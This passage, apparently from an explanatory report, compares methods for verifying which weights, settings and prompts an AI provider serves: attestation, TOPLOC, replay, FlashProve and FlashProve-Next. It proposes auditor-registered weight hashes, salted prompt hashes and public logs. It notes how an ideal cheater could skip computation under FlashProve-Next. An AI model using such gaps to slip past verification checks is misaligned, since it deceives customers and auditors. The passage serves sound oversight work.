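| Attestation | If it covers the weights and engine settings | If it covers the engine settings | If it covers the weights and the request goes to the attested machine | If it covers the prompt |
| TOPLOC | Some changes; FP8 left for future work | Left for future work | Yes | If the verifier knows the agreed prompt |
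| Replay with Token-DiFR | Yes, with enough tokens | FP8 cache: yes, with enough tokens | Yes | If the verifier knows the agreed prompt |
| FlashProve | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the proof covers the hidden prompt |
| FlashProve-Next | If it affects enough of the computation | Not always | Yes | Yes |

The entry for FlashProve-Next is uncertain because of its results on long texts. In Song's test with texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, an ideal cheater could skip 34% to 55% of the computation by ignoring tokens that received little attention. Additional checks reduced this to between 19% and 37%. The errors from skipping computation were no larger than those from ordinary rounding, so a stricter tolerance would also have rejected honest answers.

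Attestation would not have caught Anthropic's compiler bug of August 2025, because the servers were running the software Anthropic intended. Replay on the same kind of TPU might have reproduced the fault and missed it too, while replay on a different chip could have exposed it. FlashProve could not have produced a valid proof for a token that the sampling rule excluded, but FlashProve-Next, with its default limits, could have accepted an answer containing a few such tokens.

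If a user's app had required proof that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each answer, it would have caught Perplexity's mislabeled answers of late 2025, because an answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 would have come with the wrong hash or no valid proof. Anthropic would have had to offer such proofs, and Perplexity would have had to pass them on. The proof would also have had to cover the text that Perplexity added to each question.

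### Reference values for closed models

Customers can't calculate the expected hash of a closed model's weights because they don't have the weights. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for a particular set of weights and checking that the hash of those weights never changes. This would reveal a later substitution without disclosing the weights, but it wouldn't show whether the first version was the one that evaluators tested.

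An outside auditor could record the attested hash of the model's weights on the day of the safety tests. Customers' software would then compare the hash in each new attestation with the recorded one. If the developer changed the weights, the comparison would fail until the auditor had tested the new version and registered its hash. Neither the auditor nor the customers would need a copy of the weights.

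Outside companies already do some related work. DigiCert provides independent attestation for Google Cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), and Apple's *SOC 3* (2025) covers the controls over how it sets up its Private Cloud Compute servers. An auditor of model identity would also need to match the served weights and settings to a particular set of test results.

A single hash for the whole serving stack would change with every minor fix, and customers would soon ignore the warnings. Separate hashes for the weights, engine, settings and system prompt would show which part had changed. The auditor could then require new safety tests for new weights but only a short equivalence test for a new kernel. The auditor would need to approve several engine hashes for a model that runs on several types of chip.

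Short secrets, such as system prompts, need more protection than a hash alone. Nobody can guess billions of weights from their hash, but someone who suspects the wording of a prompt can hash that wording and see whether it matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it, and sharing that number only with the auditor.

The auditor should also publish the reference values in a log, so that a provider can't give different values to different customers. Miller describes public logs of attestations that let auditors check later what ran on a given day. Regulators could require much of this fairly soon, since *Beyond Training* estimates that providers could adapt existing TEE technology to meet a legal requirement within two to three years.
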